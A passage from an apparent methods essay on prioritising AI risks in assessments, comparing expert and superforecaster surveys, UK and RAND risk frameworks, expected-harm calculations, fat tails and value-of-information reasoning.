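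All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% picked power centralisation and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but only twentieth by severity. The team suggests that experts may have found some risks outside their own field especially salient, or cared about things the severity scale does not capture. An assessor could cite either ranking as expert opinion, but would give overreliance much more space using the concern ranking.

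Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their panel consists of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated the risks in their own specialty, where concern may be highest. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, the estimate that would be most useful in an assessment. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risks consider many of them serious, but weak evidence that any one risk has a 20% rather than a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe.

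### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older study, used much stricter definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Hadshar and the institute explain that participants made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

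Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, which might suggest that the lower estimates are more accurate. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group that often discusses forecasts.

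The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That result is less useful for judging their long-range forecasts, where they disagreed most.

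The tournament's forecasts also show that the ranking of two risks can depend on whether they are compared by the probability of catastrophe or of extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI by then was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% against 0.074%). When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so they did not allocate money by the probability of catastrophe alone.

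The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT and are now best treated as a historical record. Opinions have changed quickly since then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before its survey of April and May 2026.

### How much the definition explains

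The Delphi panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause at 0.35%, about 60 times lower than the panel's figure, and its superforecasters put it at 0.01%, about 2,000 times lower. Readers could easily conclude that the experts in the two studies hold irreconcilable views.

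The institute's newer survey, from May and June 2026, allows a better comparison because the same panel forecast both a mild event and an extreme one. The mild event was an AI-driven incident that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives very roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters by 2031. The extreme event was the tournament's catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress.

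| Event caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities (a million deaths, $100 billion, or other extreme harm) | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% | – | – |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | about 16% (by 2031) | 62% | – |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | about 18% (by 2031) | 70% | – |
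| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08–1% | 1–5% | 2–10% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

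The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians. The ranges run from slow to rapid AI progress.

Among the LEAP experts, changing the event from mild to extreme reduces the probability for 2030 or 2031 by a factor of 16 to 200, depending on the scenario. The factor of 60 between the Delphi panel and the tournament's experts lies within that range, so different definitions could account for all of it, though the comparison doesn't prove that they do. The LEAP event required only 50 deaths but left out intangible harms, the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks, and three years of AI progress separated the tournament from the Delphi study. Different definitions don't explain the remaining factor of 35, between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, because both groups answered the same question.

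Which group looks more worried also depends on how the event is defined. In 2022, superforecasters were far less concerned than experts about the extreme events, but in 2026 they were slightly more concerned about the mild one. An assessment that describes superforecasters as "sceptical about AI risk" should therefore specify which event they are sceptical about.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

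In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of existential risk probabilities in public policy, even if they were better defined, though not to forecasting as an academic activity. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons that don't depend on beliefs a reasonable person could reject. Somebody must therefore be able to justify any probability used to support such a policy.

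Past experience can justify a probability estimate. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and two sensible ways of choosing those drivers might give estimates that differ by 20%. No past event resembles human extinction through AI closely enough to support this kind of estimate. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

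Scientists can sometimes use theory to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, for example, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. The future of AI depends on technical progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists.

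That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no real track record could reveal that a forecaster greatly overstates tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%. G will therefore give a one-in-a-million risk a probability 10,000 times too high. Yet if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. The effect on their scores is tiny compared with chance variation. To be 95% sure that F scored better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With the Brier score, which is based on the squared error, one would need about a trillion.

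They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

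Much of the evidence supports those who doubt that existential risks from AI can be given reliable probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The institute had chosen the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be in a random group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who helped organise the institute's forecasting tournament on existential risk, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a few months before the tournament began, that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

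But the argument about track records applies only to tiny probabilities, and the Delphi figures are not tiny. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of turning catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, which implies an expected total of at least 1.8 catastrophes, however strongly the risks are correlated. If none happens, that will be some evidence that the estimates were too high. The greater obstacle to checking them is that people may disagree about whether a "global loss of privacy" has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting nearer, more measurable developments and warn against ambiguous outcomes.

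They also examine only the reasons why forecasts might be too high. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Like the standard of proof for a ban, this burden does not apply to an assessment, whose authors need to look for errors in both directions.

### Leaving out the number

Assessment writers who publish no probability for loss of control still have to decide whether to give it a chapter or a paragraph. If they choose a paragraph because the danger seems far-fetched, they have relied on a low probability without stating it, so readers can't dispute it.

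Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgements about probability. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies that help if the risk is negligible would not also help if it is high. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is much more useful for forecasts about 2030 than for forecasts about 2100.

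The reply shows that authors can't avoid the judgement, but not that they can make it precisely enough to divide pages by it. A sensible test is whether the decision would change within the range of credible estimates. For the death of more than 10% of humanity through AI by 2100, the medians in the table run from about 2% to 12%. If authors think a 2% chance of such an event deserves a chapter, they can include one without settling which estimate is right. But if they want to set the chapter's length in proportion to the probability, the same range allows anything from five pages to thirty.

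An assessment that gives a probability should also state the event, the date, the scenario, who answered and how widely their answers varied. Narayanan and Kapoor would also include an account of the forecasters' methods and evidence, which they praise the tournament for providing.

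## Weighting by severity and expected harm

Ranking risks by probability only makes sense once someone has set a minimum severity, because losing a day's work and losing a million lives can be equally probable. An assessor can also include severity in the ranking itself, using each risk's worst credible outcome, its expected harm, or its position on a likelihood-impact matrix. These methods can put the same risks in different orders.

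Ranking by the worst credible outcome is the simplest method, because the assessor only has to decide which outcomes are credible. It suits an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall, but it separates AI risks poorly, since people can describe how almost any of them could lead to disaster. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even with mitigations. If a 5% chance is enough to make an outcome credible, this method ranks all 24 risks equally.

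Expected harm uses every outcome. For outcomes sorted into numbered levels, the formula given earlier becomes

E = Σ p(k) × h(k)

where p(k) and h(k) are the probability and harm of level k, and Σ means the sum over all levels. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks this way and then to spend mitigation effort in proportion. That is advice about reducing risks, and it doesn't follow that pages should be divided in the same proportion.

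### What an average score hides

This example uses three invented risks and a five-level severity scale. Losses at the two lowest levels count as zero, and losses at the other three count as $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion.

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 3.05 | $5.3 billion |
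| Risk B | 10% | 20% | 25% | 28% | 17% | 3.22 | $17.3 billion |
| Risk C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3.40 | $0.4 billion |

Risk B's expected loss is 0.25 × $10 million + 0.28 × $1 billion + 0.17 × $100 billion, or about $17.3 billion. The 17% chance of catastrophe accounts for $17 billion of that. The mean scores of A and B are only 6% apart, yet B's expected loss is more than three times A's. Risk C has the highest mean score, but its expected loss is about one-fortieth of B's.

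A mean severity score can hide large differences in expected loss because it treats every step on the scale as equally large. If experts move 10 percentage points of probability from "minor" to "substantial", the mean score rises by 0.1 and the expected loss by $1 million. If they move the same 10 points from "severe" to "catastrophic", the mean score also rises by 0.1, but the expected loss rises by $9.9 billion. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied on mean severity, but at $100 billion per catastrophe, their different chances of catastrophe put their expected losses $4.9 billion apart.

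The dollar values are also judgements, and the one for the top level matters most. "Over $100 billion" includes losses of both $150 billion and $150 trillion, so assigning it a single figure means guessing the average loss within that level. An assessor who publishes expected losses should therefore state that figure and check whether a different one would change the ranking.

### How the UK government scores a risk

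The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies, combines a worst credible outcome with a matrix. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely variations are discounted. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. For malicious acts, it weighs the attackers' intent against their capability and their targets' vulnerability.

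Next, the department scores the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and economic damage, and combines them into one score. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the impacts:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
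| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Most of the likelihood and death bands cover roughly a fivefold range, so adding a risk's two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying its likelihood by its deaths. This makes the scale much better for comparing expected harm than an average of severity levels. The common standard also prevents one department from submitting a mild scenario while another submits an extreme one.

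The top band has no upper limit, which is a problem for catastrophic risks. An event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 2 million both score 5 for deaths. In the matrix of the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill is in the same cell as a failure of the drinking-water supply. That may be fine for emergency planners, who have to prepare for both, but someone deciding how much of a report to give each risk would want to know which was worse.

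The two time windows also make some comparisons misleading. The government uses two years for malicious acts because such threats change quickly. An attack with a steady 4% chance of happening in any two years scores 3. Its chance over five years is nearly 10%, and an accident with that five-year chance scores 4. A matrix of AI risks built the same way would understate the likelihood of AI-assisted crime relative to accidents with AI systems.

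Choosing a single scenario is also risky. Until 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was based on an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that plans for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19, the government began to assess impacts using several, more varied scenarios.

### Cox's proof that matrices can misrank risks

Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. He also showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

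A simple example with four cells shows how a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. A risk that is high on neither scale is rated "low", and one that is high on only one scale is rated "medium". Suppose worse harms are rarer, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected harm is 0.035, a quarter as much. Under this assumption, every medium risk has an expected harm below 0.125 and every low risk has an expected harm of at least 0.125. Anyone who uses the ratings to decide whether a medium or a low risk has the greater expected harm will therefore always be wrong, while choosing at random would be right half the time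 on average.

Cox's worst case arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as one would expect them to be for AI risks. For example, scams are common but mostly do little harm, while a permanent loss of human control would be rare but enormously harmful.

The UK's logarithmic bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. If only deaths are counted, a 24% chance of 200 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while a 6% chance of 210 deaths scores 4 for both. The second risk ranks higher even though it has about 13 expected deaths and the first has 48. Two risks in the same cell can differ by even more, since expected deaths in the 4-and-4 cell range from about 10 to 250.

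A matrix is still useful for showing officials roughly where eighty or ninety risks lie. But Cox's result is a strong reason not to use a risk's cell to decide how many pages it gets. An assessor who has numerical estimates of likelihood and impact also loses information by replacing them with scores.

### Where the UK government places AI

AI has no cell of its own in the 2025 register, which covers only "acute" risks, meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists AI among 26 "chronic" risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over a longer period. The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but departments must also show how chronic risks affect each acute risk. For example, a cyberattack may score higher because AI has made it easier.

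The government does not score chronic risks for likelihood or impact because it considers them too systemic and enduring for traditional probabilistic assessment to work well. Instead, it uses workshops, scenarios and maps of how the risks interact. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly gives policymakers a set of possible futures to plan with, and is not a statement of policy.

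The *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't score risks, and it gives them almost equal space. Each published entry is four or five pages long, with four pages each for AI and climate change and five for foodborne diseases. Equal space is easy to defend to the departments involved, but readers can't infer a risk's severity from the length of its entry.

The four pages on AI mention biased outputs, fraud, disinformation, job losses and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons, but they don't discuss humans losing control of an AI system. The chronic category fits bias and fraud reasonably well, since their harm accumulates. A sudden loss of control would be a discrete event that required an emergency response, so by the government's definitions it belongs among the acute risks, where it would need a scenario and two scores.

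### RAND's comparison with asteroids and volcanoes

The US Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, carried out the work at the research institute RAND. They compared AI with five other hazards, and their summary table has separate columns for consequences, likelihood and quality of evidence. Four of the hazards show how uneven the evidence is:

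| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, less about timing and global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
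| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

RAND gave no probability for AI, and its methods chapter includes a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Its main chart plots the geographic extent of each hazard's consequences against the quality of the evidence, with no axis for likelihood. AI still has a full chapter, like the other five hazards, so weak evidence did not reduce its coverage. The chart also shows AI twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for unaligned artificial general intelligence. An assessor who adds up expected harm has to avoid counting a pandemic caused with the help of AI twice.

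Uncertainty affected what RAND could advise. In its table of ways to reduce each risk, RAND marked responding to and recovering from an AI catastrophe as not applicable, because nobody knows enough about how one would unfold.

RAND's approach makes clear what isn't known, but it doesn't give a reader who must choose between hazards a ranking, as an expected-harm calculation would. If supereruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, the chance of one by 2100 is about 0.5%. The forecasting surveys' lowest median for AI killing more than 10% of humanity by then is about 2%. AI would therefore rank higher even if every supereruption killed that many people. But the AI estimate has weaker support, because it rests on people's judgement rather than geological evidence. An assessor who publishes such a calculation should keep RAND's third column beside it.

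### Can an invented disaster claim the whole report?

The usual objection to weighting risks by expected harm is that anyone can invent a scenario in which everybody dies and give it a probability of one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, more than researchers have counted for many other harms. If future generations count as well, a probability of one in a billion might be enough to outweigh every other risk in the report.

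This objection to covering loss of control is weaker than it looks, because the published estimates aren't tiny. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the less worried group, gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths. If that estimate were 100 times too high, there would still be about 300,000 expected deaths, and if it were 10,000 times too high, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, there would be about 3,000. Any of these figures would justify some coverage.

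The objection does rule out dividing pages in proportion to expected harm. Expected deaths from loss of control could be anywhere between 3,000 and 30 million, so its proportional share could be anything from a paragraph to nearly the whole report, and no available evidence narrows that range much. Proportional shares would be odd even with perfect numbers, since a harm a thousand times larger doesn't take a thousand times as many words to explain.

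Invented probabilities can be used to argue for either side. If someone claims, without evidence, that ignoring a scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, someone else can claim that acting on it has the same chance. Calculating expected harm is useful only when there is a reason to think one choice is more likely to kill everyone than the other.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

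Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. The central question is how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets larger. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail", and rare extremes can account for most of the expected harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The probability shrinks by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in deaths, up to 1 billion.

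| When deaths rise tenfold, probability falls by a factor of | Total expected deaths | Share from the billion-death disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 70 | 14% |
| 5 | 1,270 | 50% |

In the first row, the assessor can ignore the extremes. In the last row, half of the total depends on an event with a probability of about one in 1.6 million, which nobody could have measured. All three rows begin with the same 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, so data on smaller disasters alone may not be enough to tell which row applies.

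In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that limited knowledge itself produces fat tails. Scientists have few observations of how the planet responds to a large rise in greenhouse gases, so they are uncertain about both the average response and the spread of possible responses. Uncertainty about the spread thickens the tail. Weitzman combined this with a common economic assumption, that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these conditions, the amount people today should give up to secure a little consumption in the future becomes infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

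Weitzman didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. An analyst can make the expected loss finite by capping how bad a catastrophe can be, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. His practical complaint was that ordinary cost-benefit studies look precise because they leave out the extreme outcomes, which matter most.

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that expected harm is infinite only under special assumptions, namely that the tail is sufficiently fat and that harm grows without bound as consumption approaches zero. If the harm from extinction is very large but finite, expected harm is finite too, and people's everyday choices suggest that they accept small risks of death for limited benefits. He also objected that the theorem would apply to many other conceivable catastrophes, including asteroid impacts, and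 that society can't give unlimited resources to all of them. He added that people can learn as the climate changes and correct their policies before the worst happens.

Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, because the number of people is finite and so even the fattest tail in the table above gives a finite total. Weitzman is still right on the narrower point that when the tail is fat, the total depends mostly on the events we know least about. His argument about limited data also applies to AI, since researchers have even less data than climate scientists do.

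The learning argument is harder to apply to AI. Temperatures rise over decades, so governments have time to correct a failing climate policy, but a sudden loss of control over AI might leave them no early cases to learn from.

### Plausibility thresholds

A simple way to guard against invented disasters is to set a plausibility threshold, discard every scenario below it and rank the rest. UK government assessments have used such thresholds for years. The *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, a forerunner of the current register, excluded "highly implausible scenarios" before choosing its worst cases, and the *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise discounts extreme or implausible variations.

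Neither phrase gives a number, and the register's lowest likelihood band, under 0.2%, has no lower limit. Choosing the cut-off therefore takes judgement, and the choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In the invented example, a cut-off of 10% excludes risk A's 5% chance of catastrophe, which accounts for $5 billion of its $5.3 billion expected loss, but keeps risk B's 17% chance. A's expected loss then drops from about a third of B's to about a seventieth.

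A threshold can accidentally exclude a serious risk if assessors apply it to detailed scenarios. Suppose humans could lose control of an AI system in twenty separate scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance. A threshold of 0.5% excludes all of them, although the chance that at least one happens is almost 2%. Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable and therefore more likely to be excluded. Assessors should therefore apply the threshold to the whole event, "humans permanently lose control", before dividing it into scenarios.

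When nobody can estimate a risk's probability well, asking how the harm would happen is more workable than assigning a number. The assessor checks whether each step has some support from theory, experiments or partial precedents. Engineered pandemics pass this test because pathogens have caused pandemics before and researchers have studied how AI changes the expertise required. Loss of control passes if researchers can show the relevant capabilities and behaviour in tests. A scenario that is given a one-in-a-million chance but no account of how it would happen fails, however many deaths it involves. Assessors can use this test to decide which risks to include, but not how prominently to place them in the summary.

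### Rights, money and deaths

Comparing AI risks by expected harm requires a single unit, but the harms differ in kind. Fraud costs victims money, an engineered pandemic would kill people, and a biased hiring tool violates applicants' rights to equal treatment. Anyone who puts these on one scale has decided how much each counts relative to the others, perhaps without intending to.

Comparing where the bands begin gives a rough estimate of the rates. On the UK scale, the top band starts just above 1,000 deaths or at about £10 billion, which implies £10 million per death. On the Delphi study's scale, "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The scales' designers probably didn't intend these figures as prices. But relative to deaths, the Delphi scale treats financial losses as at least a hundred times worse than the UK scale does, so a ranking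 based on it would place fraud higher.

Harm to rights is even harder to weigh. The Delphi study's severity scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech has put online, places an event with 1 to 99 casualties on the same level as institutionalised discrimination or rights violations affecting thousands of people. Some readers will think this undervalues lives and others that it undervalues rights, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems, so the organisers asked experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main severity chart.

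Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. If one hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants at random and another wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants from a single minority, the number of lost jobs is the same, but the second tool is biased because the losses fall on one group. UK departments collect separate qualitative information about effects on vulnerable groups, so these effects remain visible but don't count towards the impact score.

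An assessor can avoid choosing an exchange rate between harms by reporting deaths, financial losses and rights violations in separate columns. If one risk is worse in every column, it ranks higher whatever the reader's values. Otherwise, the assessor can calculate the exchange rate at which the ranking changes. Suppose risk P is expected to cause 1,000 deaths and 10,000 serious rights violations, and risk Q 100 deaths and 1 million violations. P causes 900 more deaths and Q causes 990,000 more violations, so P ranks first only for readers who think one death is worse than 1,100 violations.

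## Weighting by decision relevance

To weight risks by decision relevance, assessors first list the decisions their readers will probably face before the next edition, and the options in each. They then give the most space to findings that could lead a reader to choose a different option. Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to let hospitals use AI to translate for patients, allow it only if a human interpreter checks the output, or forbid it. Findings on the AI's error rate in each language, or on how often interpreters catch the errors, could change the ministry's choice. The assessors would leave out the number of tourists who use translation apps, however good the data, because it couldn't affect the decision.

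### Getting the right science

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, made the case for this approach in two reports on health and environmental risks. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that assessors have to get the science right and also direct their analysis to the questions on which a decision depends. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added that an assessment is much more useful when assessors know which options the decision-maker is considering.

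The 1996 report gives examples of expensive studies that answered the wrong question. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. According to the National Academies, it ran to 2,000 pages, drew on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion, and still didn't settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer. Even a definitive answer would have been of limited use, because officials needed the reassessment for decisions such as where to put waste incinerators, which also involved many other hazardous chemicals and many concerns besides cancer. Residents might have cared more about whether it was fair to put another toxic site in a community that already had several.

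The US government also spent heavily on studying whether radioactive material would leak from Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury nuclear waste. No comprehensive study compared burial with leaving the waste in surface storage for a few more decades, which the nuclear regulator considered acceptably safe. Opponents also asked why a region without nuclear power plants should take the waste, a question the leakage studies could not help answer.

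These cases show that good science can fail to inform a decision, but they don't show that starting from the decision produces better policy. There is some evidence that starting there saves work. In one EPA project that the National Academies cite, an early review of the plan showed that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary for the question.

Listing decisions first could also confine a report to options that governments have already thought of. The 2009 report accepts that for some complex problems it may be best to assess the health risks thoroughly before considering controls, as the United States has done with air pollution. In a project on Florida's Everglades, more than 100 scientists instead began by asking what condition people wanted the ecosystem to be in, and came up with policy options that nobody had previously considered.

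### Sutton's criticism of the IPCC

In *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (2019), the climate scientist Rowan Sutton argued that people who manage risks need to know both what is likely and how bad things could get, and that the IPCC's working group on physical science had concentrated overwhelmingly on what is likely. For example, its 2013 summary called a collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century "very unlikely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance of up to 10%, but gave no information about what a collapse would do. To decide whether to prepare for a collapse with a chance of, say, 5%, a coastal planner would need to know how far the sea would rise if it happened.

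Sutton blames the order in which the IPCC plans its reports. The IPCC plans the overall synthesis long after scientists have decided what each working group will cover, and he thinks the synthesis should be planned first. He also blames a fear of being accused of scaremongering and a habit, inherited from weather forecasting, of treating the scientist's job as attaching likelihoods to outcomes. Where nobody can estimate a likelihood, he recommends describing a severe but physically plausible scenario in detail. For extreme events in today's climate, he wants more work on estimating probabilities, because an emergency planner needs to know whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 200,000.

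His argument is stronger on what to say about each risk than on how to divide pages between risks. The IPCC could easily have added one more sentence on the Atlantic currents. But his argument still gives assessors a reason not to drop an outcome from the summary merely because they think it unlikely.

### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure how much a finding could improve a decision by the value of information. The simplest version is the value of perfect information:

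value = expected result of choosing after learning the truth − best expected result of choosing now

In symbols, where p(t) is the probability that t is the truth and u(a, t) is the result of choosing option a in that case:

V = Σ p(t) × maxₐ u(a, t) − maxₐ Σ p(t) × u(a, t)

Knowing the truth lets someone choose the best option for each case instead of having to choose one option for all of them.

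In an invented example, a precaution costs 1 and completely prevents a harm of 100. The probability of the harm is either 0.1% or 5%, and experts consider the two equally likely. Without the precaution, the expected harm is 2.55, the average of 0.1 and 5. This is more than the precaution costs, so the best choice now is to take it.

Suppose a study reveals which probability is correct before the reader decides. If it is 5%, the reader takes the precaution, for a loss of 1. If it is 0.1%, the reader skips the precaution and faces an expected loss of 0.1. The average loss is half of 1 plus half of 0.1, or 0.55. Without the study, the reader would take the precaution and lose 1, so the information is worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

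The table adds two more invented cases with the same precaution and the same harm.

| Possible probabilities, equally likely | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost after learning the truth | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 5% | Take the precaution | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2% or 5% | Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% or 0.5% | Do without | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

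The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability is above 1%, which is its cost divided by the harm it prevents. Learning the true probability is useful only if some of the possible values are above 1% and others are below it. The expected harm without the precaution is higher in the second row (3.5) than in the first, but the information has no value there because the precaution is worth taking whichever value is true.

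The same test applies to real forecasts, such as the survey medians of about 2% to 12% for the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Narrowing that range would not help a government decide on a precaution it would take at a probability of 1%, but it might help a great deal if the government would take the precaution only above 5%.

Scientists can find these results counterintuitive because they tend to value a study for what it adds to general knowledge. The National Academies point out that a small survey of how many firms still use a nearly obsolete technology could be more useful for a particular decision than a large and important scientific study. The survey might show that banning the technology would be cheap, while the study might not change how the options rank.

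Real studies are also imperfect, which can make them worthless for a decision. Suppose that the study in the first row identifies the correct probability only 80% of the time. If it points to 0.1%, there is still a 20% chance that the truth is 5%, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08. That is more than the precaution costs, so the reader should take the precaution whatever the study finds. If the study were right 90% of the time, the expected harm after a 0.1% result would be 0.59. The reader could then skip the precaution, and the study would be worth about 0.2.

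Waiting for the study may do more harm than the study is worth, which is a simple case of the evidence dilemma. Suppose the study is perfect, but a fifth of the risk falls before it is finished. A reader who waits without protection faces an expected loss of 0.51 before the study is finished and 0.54 afterwards. The total is 1.05, slightly more than the loss of 1 from taking the precaution at once.

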